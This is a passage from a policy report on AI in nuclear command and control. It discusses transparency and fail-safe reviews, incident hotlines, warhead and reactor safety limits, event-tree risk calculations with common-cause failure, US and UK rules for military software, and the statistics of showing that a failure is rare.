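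A government could make the exercise more informative by publishing facts about its procedure, such as who tests a model, whether the testers work for the developer, who can block the model's use, and whether testing restarts after each update. Knowing that an independent office evaluates a sensor does not enable an enemy to spoof it. Publishing the list of conditions the tests cover would be riskier, because an enemy could exploit any condition missing from it.

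Past incidents are safer to publish once engineers have repaired the fault. The Senate report of October 1980 could describe the false alarms at NORAD in some detail because the cause was a faulty chip, which technicians could replace. A machine-learning model is harder to repair. Retraining may make an error rarer without removing it, or introduce a new one. A full account of the incident would then reveal a weakness that still exists. Rather than publish that account or stay silent, a government could disclose the date, the consequences and how the operators caught the error, and leave out what triggered it.

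Even a summary risk estimate, a single number with no technical detail, could help a rival. A government might disclose, for instance, how many false alarms it expects to reach the president per decade. With a given set of sensors, fewer false alarms mean more missed attacks, so a rival that knew roughly how good the sensors were could infer from a very low false-alarm rate that the system was slow to report an attack. The estimate also needs good evidence behind it, or it reassures people falsely.

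Full test results would give overseers the best evidence. An attacker would learn much less from an average error rate than from a breakdown by weather, sensor and type of missile, which would show which conditions to wait for or create. But a safety reviewer needs that breakdown most. Any public version detailed enough to help the reviewer would also help the attacker, so the breakdown should go only to people who can review it in secret.

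### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review gives such people a reason to look. In it, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways weapons could be used by mistake, by accident or without authority. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the ELN, Berghofer (2025) traces the term "fail-safe" to US Air Force planning in 1958, under which bombers would take off on warning but turn back unless specifically ordered to continue to their targets.

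The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. An independent commission conducted the first from 1990 to 1992, examining whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still execute a genuine order in time. It briefed Congress in secret. Public references to its work are scarce, but Berghofer finds evidence that it led to at least one change: in the late 1990s the Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

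Congress ordered another review in December 2021, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), says the review ended in 2024. The Trump administration took office soon afterwards, and by October 2025 it had announced neither the findings nor any plan to act on them. Berghofer assumed that even Congress had not yet heard the results. It is therefore unclear whether the reviewers examined AI. Su and colleagues want any such review to cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

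The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, had campaigned for the US review since 2020 and now wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one. NTI and its partners have held workshops with experts and officials in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* explains that part of the appeal is that each state can conduct a review without negotiating with others. Nor does it have to share the results. This makes a review easy to accept and potentially useful for safety, but a rival may learn only that it took place.

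British officials opposed an independent review on the American model at a meeting in London in October 2024, according to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). They argued that an outside review might be redundant because Britain has a single nuclear weapon system, an in-house body reviews it continuously, and the United States checks the arrangements every year under a 1958 defence agreement. They conceded that an outside review could, in theory, "review the reviewers".

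They may be right, but almost no outsider can tell. At the time of the meeting, British ministers could not say anything about the review mechanism, even to Parliament. NTI found that the fullest public description was a 2016 blog post by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who had been responsible for the annual report on the deterrent's vulnerabilities. Gower wrote that he was confident the work was comprehensive, but that he could not give details.

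France publishes much more. Its public Defence Code has a section on government control of the nuclear deterrent, which explains who is responsible for what and separates the people who carry out the nuclear mission from those who ensure its security. The government last revised this section substantially in 2024, to deal with new threats to information systems, and reports to parliament on the arrangements. Berghofer cites this as proof that a state can describe its safeguards without compromising secrets.

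France has disclosed the structure of its safeguards but not their performance. Even so, its published laws contain the kind of information that British ministers could not give to Parliament. The two countries are close allies with fairly small arsenals based mainly on submarines, so unless France is running a risk that its critics have overlooked, some British secrecy must be habit.

### Whether a rival would believe it

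An obvious objection to all these proposals is that unverified disclosure is cheap talk, meaning a message that the sender can send without sacrifice and the receiver cannot check. A government that had put AI in its launch chain would have as much reason to deny it as a government that had not. If both would issue the same denial, a rival cannot use it to tell them apart. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the denial does not raise the rival's chance of detecting a violation above what its own spying provides.

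A state that opened some of its AI systems to inspectors and closed others for legitimate reasons could expect suspicion, as Iraq's experience suggests. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, but Washington did not believe its denials. Iraq had hidden programmes before, and American officials took its obstruction of inspectors at certain sites as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was mainly protecting Saddam Hussein from the inspectors, who wanted access to his palaces and to an office in charge of both concealing weapons and guarding him.

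The objection is weaker when a statement is specific. A promise of human control is so vague that hardly any discovery would refute it. But if a government falsely declared that no machine-learning component authenticates launch orders, a single leaked contract could expose the lie, and any of thousands of engineers, officers and contractors might leak it. That risk gives rivals some reason to believe a specific claim, especially from a country with a free press and an inquisitive legislature. Russia and China can hide a lie more easily, so they would need to offer more evidence to be believed.

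Even statements that can't be verified can be informative when the two sides partly want the same thing, and neither Washington nor Moscow wants a war that begins with a software error. If one of them described how it guards against automation bias, the other could copy the method without having to trust that its rival uses it.

Disclosure would also benefit a government even if it persuaded nobody abroad, because to publish an accurate list of uses, the government must first find out where its AI is. Shanahan's worry about adjacent systems suggests that a government may not know. Officials who had to sign a public statement that no generative model contributes to nuclear warning would have a strong incentive to check.

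Readers who remain unconvinced need evidence that a rival can examine for itself, through inspection or technical proof. Providing such evidence makes the same trade-off more severe.

### Disclosure to overseers at home

A state can avoid much of the trade-off between disclosure and secrecy by giving the most sensitive information to its own legislators, auditors or independent reviewers. They can study failure modes in a secure room without revealing them to an enemy, though an enemy could still recruit one of them.

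NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) recommended that Congress oversee the US fail-safe review and its results. Another NTI fact sheet called for significant input from scientists and the private sector. Congress had written some independence for the review into the law. In both American reviews, the reviewers had access to classified information but came from outside the organisations that build and operate nuclear weapons. This method is limited because Congress could order a review, but by late 2025 there was no public sign that the new administration had acted on it.

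British legislators have received less information. Lord Browne asked the government in March 2023 whether it would conduct a review like the American one. Su and colleagues report that when a member of the Lords asked about AI in NC3 in 2025, the Ministry of Defence replied that it was studying the risks of AI in sensitive uses and ways to reduce them. The ministry didn't say in that reply whether Britain uses AI in NC3, who is doing the research or when it will end. A minister could have given the name and remit of the reviewing body without helping an enemy.

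Su and colleagues suggest that regulators could impose stricter standards on AI for nuclear systems even inside classified programmes. Their model is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts civilian AI systems by risk and places more duties on suppliers of the riskier ones. Such a regulator would need the power to see failed tests and rejected proposals, because a government that selects the evidence can make an unsafe system look safe. It would also need staff who understand machine learning well enough to argue with the developers.

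Secrecy also weakens domestic oversight. A legislator who hears something troubling in a classified briefing cannot take it to an outside expert, and voters cannot tell whether the legislator asked good questions. An unclassified summary would help, and a rival would gain little from it. The overseers could publish how many components they examined, how many they sent back for changes, and whether they found any that broke the government's own rules on human control.

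A state could also brief its allies, as a middle option between informing only its legislature and informing the public. Berghofer proposes that the United States, Britain and France give classified briefings on their review mechanisms to other NATO members, which depend on those arsenals for protection. She expects this to be easier than a discussion under the NPT, where the three governments would face adversaries and critics of nuclear weapons.

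Rivals would get only indirect reassurance from any of this. Coe and Vaynman consider an arrangement that might reassure them more, in which a neutral third party sees everything and reports only whether the state is keeping its commitment. This would resolve the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the third party and believe that no intelligence service had penetrated it, in the way the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

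### Warning a rival about an incident

A state sometimes needs to tell a rival about a failure within minutes. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, often called the accidents agreement. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They would send urgent messages over the hotline they had set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

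Another article requires the two sides to notify each other if warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with these systems or their communications, whenever such an event could create a risk of nuclear war. As written, this would cover some AI failures. For example, if operators noticed that someone was feeding false data to an early-warning model, that would be a sign of interference.

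It would probably not cover the failure described earlier, in which a model misclassifies a conventional strike on a radar station as the start of a nuclear war. The missiles in that example are real and identified, and nobody has interfered with anything. A notification duty can work only after someone has recognised the error, and officers who accept the model's output would see no incident to report.

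The record of the agreement is also mixed. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such errors. As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union did not tell Washington about its own false alarm of September 1983. Governments dislike admitting to an enemy that their warning systems have failed, especially at a time of tension, when the admission would be most useful.

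A notification need not reveal much. The sender can say that a report of an attack was false, that other sensors have contradicted it, and that aircraft are returning to base, without disclosing what caused the model's error. Making the message credible is harder, because a government about to attack would also want its enemy to believe that the activity on its airfields was a mistake. The message is more convincing if the recipient can see by satellite that the aircraft are landing.

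Su and colleagues recommend adapting existing hotlines to AI, or creating new bilateral ones for incidents in AI-related operations. They consider India and Pakistan a particularly relevant case. AI-generated deepfakes spread widely during the two countries' fighting in May 2025, and either government could at least have used an official hotline to deny a fake order or speech.

The United States and China took a step in this direction in September 2026, when Washington announced a channel for AI incidents. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) describes it more cautiously, as a proposal for an alert system covering AI safety issues that could threaten national security. That wording could cover a failure in NC3, or it could be limited to rogue commercial models. To be useful in a nuclear crisis, the channel would need an agreed definition of an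 incident, a deadline for reporting it, and officials on both sides who answer at any hour. The last condition matters because Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

The United Nations has created a place to discuss these definitions. In June 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) describes the centre's work as research, dialogue and practical help, including guidance for national defence strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms. UNIDIR also planned to launch a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers on 22 October. Two days before that date, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, warned that the margin for human judgment was narrowing, "including in the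 nuclear domain". According to ETV Bharat, he was vague about what the forum would do.

The lexicon may be the most useful part for nuclear weapons. Russia opposed the 2025 General Assembly resolution partly because definitions were missing, and Berghofer notes that even "fail-safe" is hard to translate into Russian or Chinese. She wants the five NPT nuclear-weapon states to write a glossary before they exchange basic principles, and British officials saw some merit in the idea. Geiss says that all five have helped to fund the UNIDIR centre, which makes it harder for any of them to dismiss its definitions as a rival's. But none of the centre's announced work involves access to NC3, so the centre could help governments describe their safeguards in comparable terms but could not check whether the descriptions were true.

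## The safety standards an AI component would have to meet

There is no official failure rate for AI in nuclear command systems, but the limits that engineers have long applied to warheads and reactors give a rough idea of how safe an AI component would have to be. These limits are easy to misread, because one in a million is a very different requirement per weapon, per accident and per year.

### Limits for warheads and reactors

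In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the weapons engineer Jason Weaver describes an early Pentagon study which assumed that Americans would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters such as earthquakes. The study recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for the less powerful atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating the risk in different ways. Some assumed that an accident had already happened and calculated the chance that the weapon would explode, while others included the small chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

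Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for US nuclear weapons, specified safety limits in a letter of 14 March 1968, quoted in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012). The limits apply before a warhead receives the signal that prepares it for use. In normal storage and operation, the probability that faulty components set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

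The Air Force still uses both numbers. Its *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) applies them to any unintended nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT, and adds limits for the functions that lead to a launch. The probability that a missile's engine ignites by accident must be below one in ten million over the missile's lifetime. For an "inadvertent programmed launch" of a ground-based missile, the limit is one in a trillion. The United States deploys about 400 such missiles, so if each just met that limit, the chance that any would launch this way would be about one in 2.5 billion over the life of the force.

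The manual also sets rules that do not depend on statistics. Neither the failure of a single component nor any two independent human errors may be enough to authorise, arm or launch a weapon. But the Air Force marks the probability of mistaken authorisation as "not applicable". A note explains that for aircraft, evaluators treat the device that unlocks the weapon as part of command and control, and must show that the weapon is safe even if somebody has already unlocked it. This is a cautious assumption for weapon design, but it means that the Air Force's numbers cover only what happens after the step where AI advice would matter most.

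Many US weapons still did not meet the limits after they were set. Weaver notes that in 1990 only half of the US stockpile had the safety features that engineers first recommended over two decades earlier. According to *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of an expert panel's findings, most of the weapons then in the stockpile needed changes to meet the criteria, and for some there was still too little data for a credible analysis.

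The "always" half of the always/never requirement is easier to measure, because repeated tests are much less informative about something that should never happen than about something that should happen nearly every time. Strategic Command's instructions for operational tests, which the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* examines, lead to an estimate of the probability that a warhead will detonate over its target.

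In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation. A country with a hundred reactors that just met this benchmark could expect one such release every 10,000 years.

### A limit on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, nonproliferation researchers Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that governments treat nuclear command and control in much the same way. States would first agree on a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use, and then set a measurable target, such as keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million per year.

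The proposal is based on the history of reactor regulation. American regulators at first told companies which safety features to build, such as several backups against a foreseen accident, without asking how likely the accident was. A large study in 1975 estimated the probabilities of different reactor accidents, and the commission made wider use of its methods after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Meanwhile, companies pressed for rules that set a result and let them choose how to achieve it. The commission gives the example of a rule that requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet, without specifying whether a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it.

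Saltini and Pan think rules of this kind suit AI because nuclear-armed states will use it in different ways and because models change faster than anyone can write rules for them. They consider "human in the loop" a rule of the older kind because it prescribes a feature, which a state can install without knowing whether it has made an accidental launch less likely. They argue that promises to keep a human in the loop create a false sense of security.

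Saltini and Pan don't derive their figure of one in ten million, but it is close to what the warhead limit implies. Suppose each of the more than 3,700 American warheads just meets the limit of one in a billion over a thirty-year lifetime. The chance of faulty components causing an accidental explosion somewhere in the stockpile would then be about one in eight million per year. This estimate leaves out fires and crashes. If Saltini and Pan's limit applied to each of the nine nuclear-armed states separately, the worldwide risk could be nearly one in a million per year. A treaty would have to specify whether the limit applied to each state or to the whole world, or it would repeat the confusion that Walske had to clear up.

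A result-based limit would also be harder to verify for nuclear weapons systems than for reactors. The commission can send inspectors into a power plant and demand the operator's calculations, but a state cannot do that at a rival's early-warning centre. Although Saltini and Pan rightly object that a ban on certain kinds of AI would be very difficult to verify, a limit on probability would be even harder. A single leak could expose a broken ban, whereas showing that a country's launch risk was one in a million and not one in ten million would require access to most of the design and a long argument among experts.

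### Working out the risk with an event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment is a way to estimate how often an accident would happen when it has never happened. Analysts pick a first fault and draw an event tree, a diagram of what could happen next that branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails. They estimate how often the first fault occurs. For each path that ends in the accident, they multiply that frequency by the probability of each failure along the path, then add the results.

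Saltini and Pan's example starts with an AI system that reports a hallucinated threat. Other systems may correct the report automatically. If they don't, human operators may notice the mistake when they check the original sensor data. If the operators also miss it, the false report reaches the people who draw up recommendations for a strike.

The following numbers are invented. An AI component produces 10 false alerts a year. The other sensors fail to correct one alert in 1,000, operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and a leader who receives a false report acts on it one time in 1,000. The expected number of accidental launches per year is

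10 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million, which is exactly at Saltini and Pan's proposed limit. None of the three safeguards is especially good. The result looks impressive because the calculation multiplies them.

Now suppose that, to save time, engineers feed the other sensors' data through the same AI model, and the operators look at a display that the model produces. When the model is wrong, the supposed cross-check is often wrong too, and the operators see a consistent picture of an attack. The first safeguard now fails one time in 10 and the second one time in two:

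10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005

The risk is now one in 2,000 per year, 5,000 times higher, only because the engineers made the safeguards no longer independent. The model produces no more false alerts than before, and a human still approves every decision.

This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards that were assumed to be independent. The mathematics of an event tree allows for it. The probability that safeguards A and B both fail is

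P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

and the second term equals B's ordinary failure rate only if A's failure makes no difference to it. An analyst who tests each safeguard separately and multiplies the results has assumed that it makes none.

Even a small dependence between two safeguards can make them much more likely to fail together. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in 1,000 will fail together one time in a million. If 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, they will fail together about one time in 91,000, or about eleven times as often. Engineers who test each safeguard separately might never notice the shared cause.

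US weapon designers rely on independent subsystems because they cannot test a device often enough to show that it fails only once in a million times, and AI designers would do so for the same reason. Wolfgang explains that the weapon designers put two subsystems in series and require each to fail no more than once in 1,000 times. Weaver warns that multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the subsystems have truly independent ways of failing, which is harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

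He also describes a case in which several safeguards failed together. In January 1961, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One had four safety mechanisms. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three, and the fourth, a simple switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. Some of the other mechanisms worked by sensing the conditions of a deliberate drop, many of which also occur when a bomb falls out of a disintegrating aircraft.

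In NC3, the best source of independence is probably the use of sensors that rely on different physics. Satellites and radars work so differently that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two AI models may be far less independent if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. An operator may also be far less independent if they can check one model's conclusion only by using another.

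A political crisis can also act as a common cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader in the first example acts on a false report one time in 1,000 on ordinary days but one time in 10 during a crisis, and that crises take up 1 per cent of the year. The crises only double the total risk for the year, but half of that risk falls within less than four days. An annual average would not show that the system was about a hundred times more dangerous on those days than on ordinary ones.

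An event tree also leaves out any accident that its analysts did not imagine. The tree above does not account for the conventional missile strike on a radar station described earlier. In that case, the satellites would confirm the warning, so the first safeguard would fail every time. An analyst who had assumed that all false alerts come from faulty data would have given that safeguard a failure rate of one in 1,000.

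### Whether anyone can calculate the real number

Saltini and Pan concede that their project may fail, because countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence or may find that the lowest risk they can reasonably achieve is still too high for humanity to accept. They also accept that probabilistic methods deal poorly with human error, organisations and safety culture, and they want to keep layers of backup safeguards whatever the calculated risk.

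They argue for these methods partly on the grounds that engineers cannot trace an AI model's faults step by step. But the opacity that rules out this older kind of analysis also makes the probabilities hard to estimate. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails because many similar valves have been used for years under known conditions. A new model designed to detect an event nobody has seen has no such record.

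Weapon engineers had the same trouble with Walske's limits. According to Weaver, who works at Sandia, a safety group there found it still virtually impossible to gauge the probabilities accurately, because too few weapons had been in accidents and the range of possible accidents was too large. The engineers kept the limits but tried a new way to meet them, designing components whose behaviour in an accident they could predict from simple physical properties. A later section explains how. The equivalent for software that interprets events is much less clear.

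NTI's *A Perfect Record* lists similar problems with risk assessments for nuclear weapons generally, including scarce data, unforeseen accidents, and subjective judgments. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of its safety manual, says the analysis of how a weapon might launch by accident "may or may not be quantitative".

The engineer Martin Hellman, who has applied these methods to the wider question of whether nuclear deterrence will fail, argues that an estimate is useful even if it is only accurate to within a factor of ten or even a hundred. He would accept a failure rate of one in 100 million per year, which is comparable to the risk of an asteroid impact that wipes out humanity. At 1 per cent per year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war.

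Hellman's argument justifies drawing the tree, but it doesn't make Saltini and Pan's limit enforceable. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred can reveal a very unsafe design, like the shared display in the example above, but it can't show whether a good design meets a limit of one in ten million or only one in 100,000. The tree is probably most useful for comparing two designs, since many of the doubtful numbers are the same in both and cancel out.

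Saltini and Pan suggest that the effort would be worthwhile even if it failed, because failure would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That goes a little too far, because if nobody can calculate the risk, it remains unknown whether human control is enough. A government would still have a good reason to keep AI away from the functions it could not assess.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

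In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that military AI is avoiding limits that apply to other dangerous technologies. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Most of their examples concern conventional warfare and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but they intend the argument to apply to defence systems in general.

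Khlaaf and West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found risk analysis. Starr distinguished between how large a risk is, which experts can answer, and how much risk people are willing to bear, which in a democracy is for the public and its representatives to decide. Khlaaf and West say that nobody has asked the public the second question about AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have instead supplied their own answer under the pretext of an arms race with China.

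Khlaaf and West claim that this has happened partly through changes in vocabulary. In older engineering fields, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It has to meet a limit that somebody else has set. Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers now use the term for arguments about a model's general behaviour, often with no numerical limit. They raise a similar objection to general benchmarks. They point out that aviation regulators certify a specific design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence of how it would perform in command and control.

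As an example of an established limit, Saltini and Pan cite safety integrity levels, the grades that engineers give to protective systems. At the highest grade, a system may fail between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the times it is needed. A single safeguard of this grade would not be enough for the event tree above. With 10 false alerts a year, even a safeguard that failed only once in 100,000 times would let one through every 10,000 years, a thousand times more often than their limit allows.

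Khlaaf and West's history of American safety limits fits reactors better than warheads. They say the limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation, including for nuclear systems during the Cold War, but Walske set the warhead limits in a letter from one part of the government to another. They also assume there are established limits that military AI could escape, which is true for software that arms a weapon. However, the Air Force manual sets no numerical limit for the judgment that an attack is under way, so AI may be entering a part of the system that never had one.

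Starr distinguishes individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying in a year, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit on individual risk of about one in 10,000 per year, roughly the level that people accept in daily life. A one in 10,000 annual chance of a war that killed everybody would just meet that limit, but hardly anyone would call it acceptable, so a limit for NC3 has to consider societal risk. For nuclear war, societal risk is the stricter measure, although Khlaaf and West associate reliance on it with armies and autocracies.

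Khlaaf and West also reject the idea that AI is safe enough once it does as well as an average human. The people who set limits for reactors and similar systems never made that comparison, because those systems had no human equivalent. More importantly, AI fails differently from humans and less predictably. Suppose that an officer and a model each misread one radar track in 1,000. If the officer mostly misreads faint or ambiguous tracks, a colleague will know which ones to double-check. The model might misread a clear track because of some detail in its training data, and every copy of it would make the same mistake. The model's errors are therefore more dangerous, even though its error rate is the same. They add that people have already used comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable self-driving cars.

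A supporter of AI in early warning could reply that any new component would replace part of a system that is not known to be safe either. That system produced the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. If a model made false alarms half as likely without missing more attacks, a government that rejected it for failing to meet an ideal standard would be choosing the more dangerous system. Saltini and Pan's general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, is also relative to the present risk.

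This reply is persuasive up to a point, but it does not justify using the average human as the standard. It supports comparing the whole warning system with and without the model, including in cases where several safeguards fail together. A model that finds faults in the sensors could easily pass that comparison while one that merges their data fails it, even if both beat the average officer. The comparison should also come with an absolute limit on risk, because a small improvement can still leave a system far too dangerous.

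### The rules in force

The Pentagon already has many safety rules, some of them very demanding. They mostly cover the weapons and the signals that operate them, and hardly cover the information that leads to an order.

The most general standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's standard for system safety. Engineers list a system's hazards, grade each by severity and probability, and then reduce the risk or get a senior official to accept it. The Air Force requires a preliminary assessment of this kind for its nuclear weapon systems. For hardware, the standard offers numerical probability grades, the lowest of which above zero is less than one in a million over an item's lifetime. Engineers can't use past failures to estimate how often a program will fail, as they can with a switch, so they grade software by how much control it has over the hazard. That grade determines how thoroughly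 they must analyse and test it.

This standard suits nuclear warning badly in two ways. Its most severe category, "catastrophic", starts at a single death, so a fatal vehicle accident and a nuclear war get the same severity rating. It also generally treats software that only informs a person as having less control than software that acts by itself. That is sensible when the person has time and other evidence, but a president may have only a few minutes and a single assessment.

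The Department of Defense also has four standards specific to nuclear weapons. They require "positive measures" to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure. A strike that a president orders because a model has misclassified a conventional attack would meet all four standards, since the launch is deliberate, the order is genuine, and the weapons remain secure until the crew fires them.

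The Pentagon's methods of analysis have the same gap. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual distinguishes an unauthorised launch, which is deliberate and comes before a war order, from an inadvertent one, which nobody intends. An authorised launch based on false information fits neither definition. The omission made some sense when the rules dealt with hardware and disobedient crews, because other offices were responsible for the quality of warning. But a launch based on false information is the failure that AI in warning and decision support is most likely to cause.

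The strictest rules for software are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). They cover any program that handles data used to target, authorise, arm, launch, release or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make it safe. For the most critical programs, the organisation that checks the software must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer. It writes its own tests and keeps its findings from the developer, and in the most demanding type of review it also looks for sabotage. For machine learning, this secrecy would also prevent the developer from training a model to pass those particular tests.

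A large neural network would have great difficulty passing such a review. The reviewers should evaluate the program's source code, all of which should be "intelligible and easily audited". A network's code may be quite short, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that it acquired in training. The Air Force counts parameters and data files as software if they affect what the weapon system does, and nobody can audit a billion parameters by reading them. (The text says "should", which leaves some room for exceptions.)

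Updates would be a problem too. The Air Force allows a lighter check if a developer changes a system but not its nuclear code, and an independent office finds the change unlikely to affect nuclear functions. In an ordinary program, engineers can often show that changing one part does not affect another. Retraining a network can alter all of its parameters, so a retrained model in a nuclear function would need something closer to a full review each time.

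But much of the AI that officials want would fall outside these rules. Early-warning software would fall outside them because it doesn't arm or launch anything. Software that plans aircraft missions is explicitly exempt from nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targets into the weapon system. The exemption relies on a human in the loop and assumes that the person's intent is sound, regardless of what software helped to form it.

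The route-finding AI that Major General Neuman wants is a less obvious case. The Air Force reasons that a component has no safety impact on an encrypted order if it passes the order on without being able to read or meaningfully change it. The same would presumably apply to a program that only picks a route. However, software that could block a command to make a weapon safe counts as critical, so the AI's classification would depend on which messages it routed. The rules may have changed since. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), staff were rewriting them in June 2025 and expected to publish the new version later that year.

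Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on military AI, covers autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to leave the people who command and operate these weapons an appropriate degree of judgment about when to use force, developers to test the weapons realistically, and senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive would presumably apply to a nuclear-armed drone, but it does not apply to a model that interprets satellite data, because such a model is not a weapon.

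Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, not only in weapons, so as written, it should apply to British NC3. It makes senior officers responsible for the risks and requires teams to show that their AI is dependable, but it lets each team decide what counts as dependable enough.

| Rule | Does it reach NC3? | Does it set a failure rate? |
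|---|---|---|
| US Air Force weapon design criteria | Only the equipment that arms, releases or launches weapons | Yes, down to one in a trillion, but none for authorisation |
| US Air Force software criteria | Software that handles critical signals, not early warning or mission planning | Not for AI; they rely on independent review |
| MIL-STD-882E | Yes, as a general method for military systems | For hardware, but not for software |
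| Directive 3000.09 | Only autonomous functions in weapons | No |
| JSP 936 | Apparently yes, in Britain | No |

The people who apply the American rules have also lost some of their independence and numbers. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut by roughly half. That office independently oversees tests of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI and set up a board with the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. The nuclear certification rules are largely Pentagon and Air Force documents, so the board might in principle be able to waive them, though it is unclear whether anyone intends to use it that way. The strategy is close to what Khlaaf and West had warned about nine months earlier.

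The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends a standard method for judging AI in NC3, which would fill part of the gap. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply it together. Testers would measure how often a model invents information when given data close to what it would handle in service, and would simulate hacking attacks on it. They would also watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, which would provide some evidence about the second safeguard in the event tree. The Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency, DARPA, would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for the arsenal. The memo does not propose a maximum failure rate, so officials could follow its method completely and still have no threshold for rejecting a model.

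## How much testing it takes to show that a failure is rare

If a government did set a maximum failure rate for AI in NC3, testers would have to show that a model met it. The obvious method is to run the model many times and count the errors. This works well for common errors, but the lower the maximum rate, the more tests it takes to show that the model meets it.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the result of one test has no effect on the next. The system passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. Testers who see one can therefore exclude any p that would have given the run a chance of less than some small number α. This requires (1 − p)^n ≤ α, or

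n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the number of failure-free tests needed is roughly 3/p.

To show that a failure happens less than one time in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Saltini and Pan propose that the probability of an accidental launch should be below one in ten million per year. To show that a system meets that limit, testers would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch, which by the same rule excludes only an annual probability above about one in 27.

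"95 per cent confidence" means that a system exactly as bad as the limit would pass such a test one time in 20. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how many of the systems tested fail to meet it. If the system fails once during the trial, the number of tests needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

The rule applies only if the tests resemble real use (a later section covers what happens when they don't), somebody knows the right answer to each test, and the system stays the same throughout. The last condition is hard to meet in machine learning. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that engineers cannot remove an individual error from a trained network by adjusting its parameters, because they do not know where the network went wrong. They can retrain it, but that produces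 a different model, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free tests restarts at zero.

### The two papers of 1993

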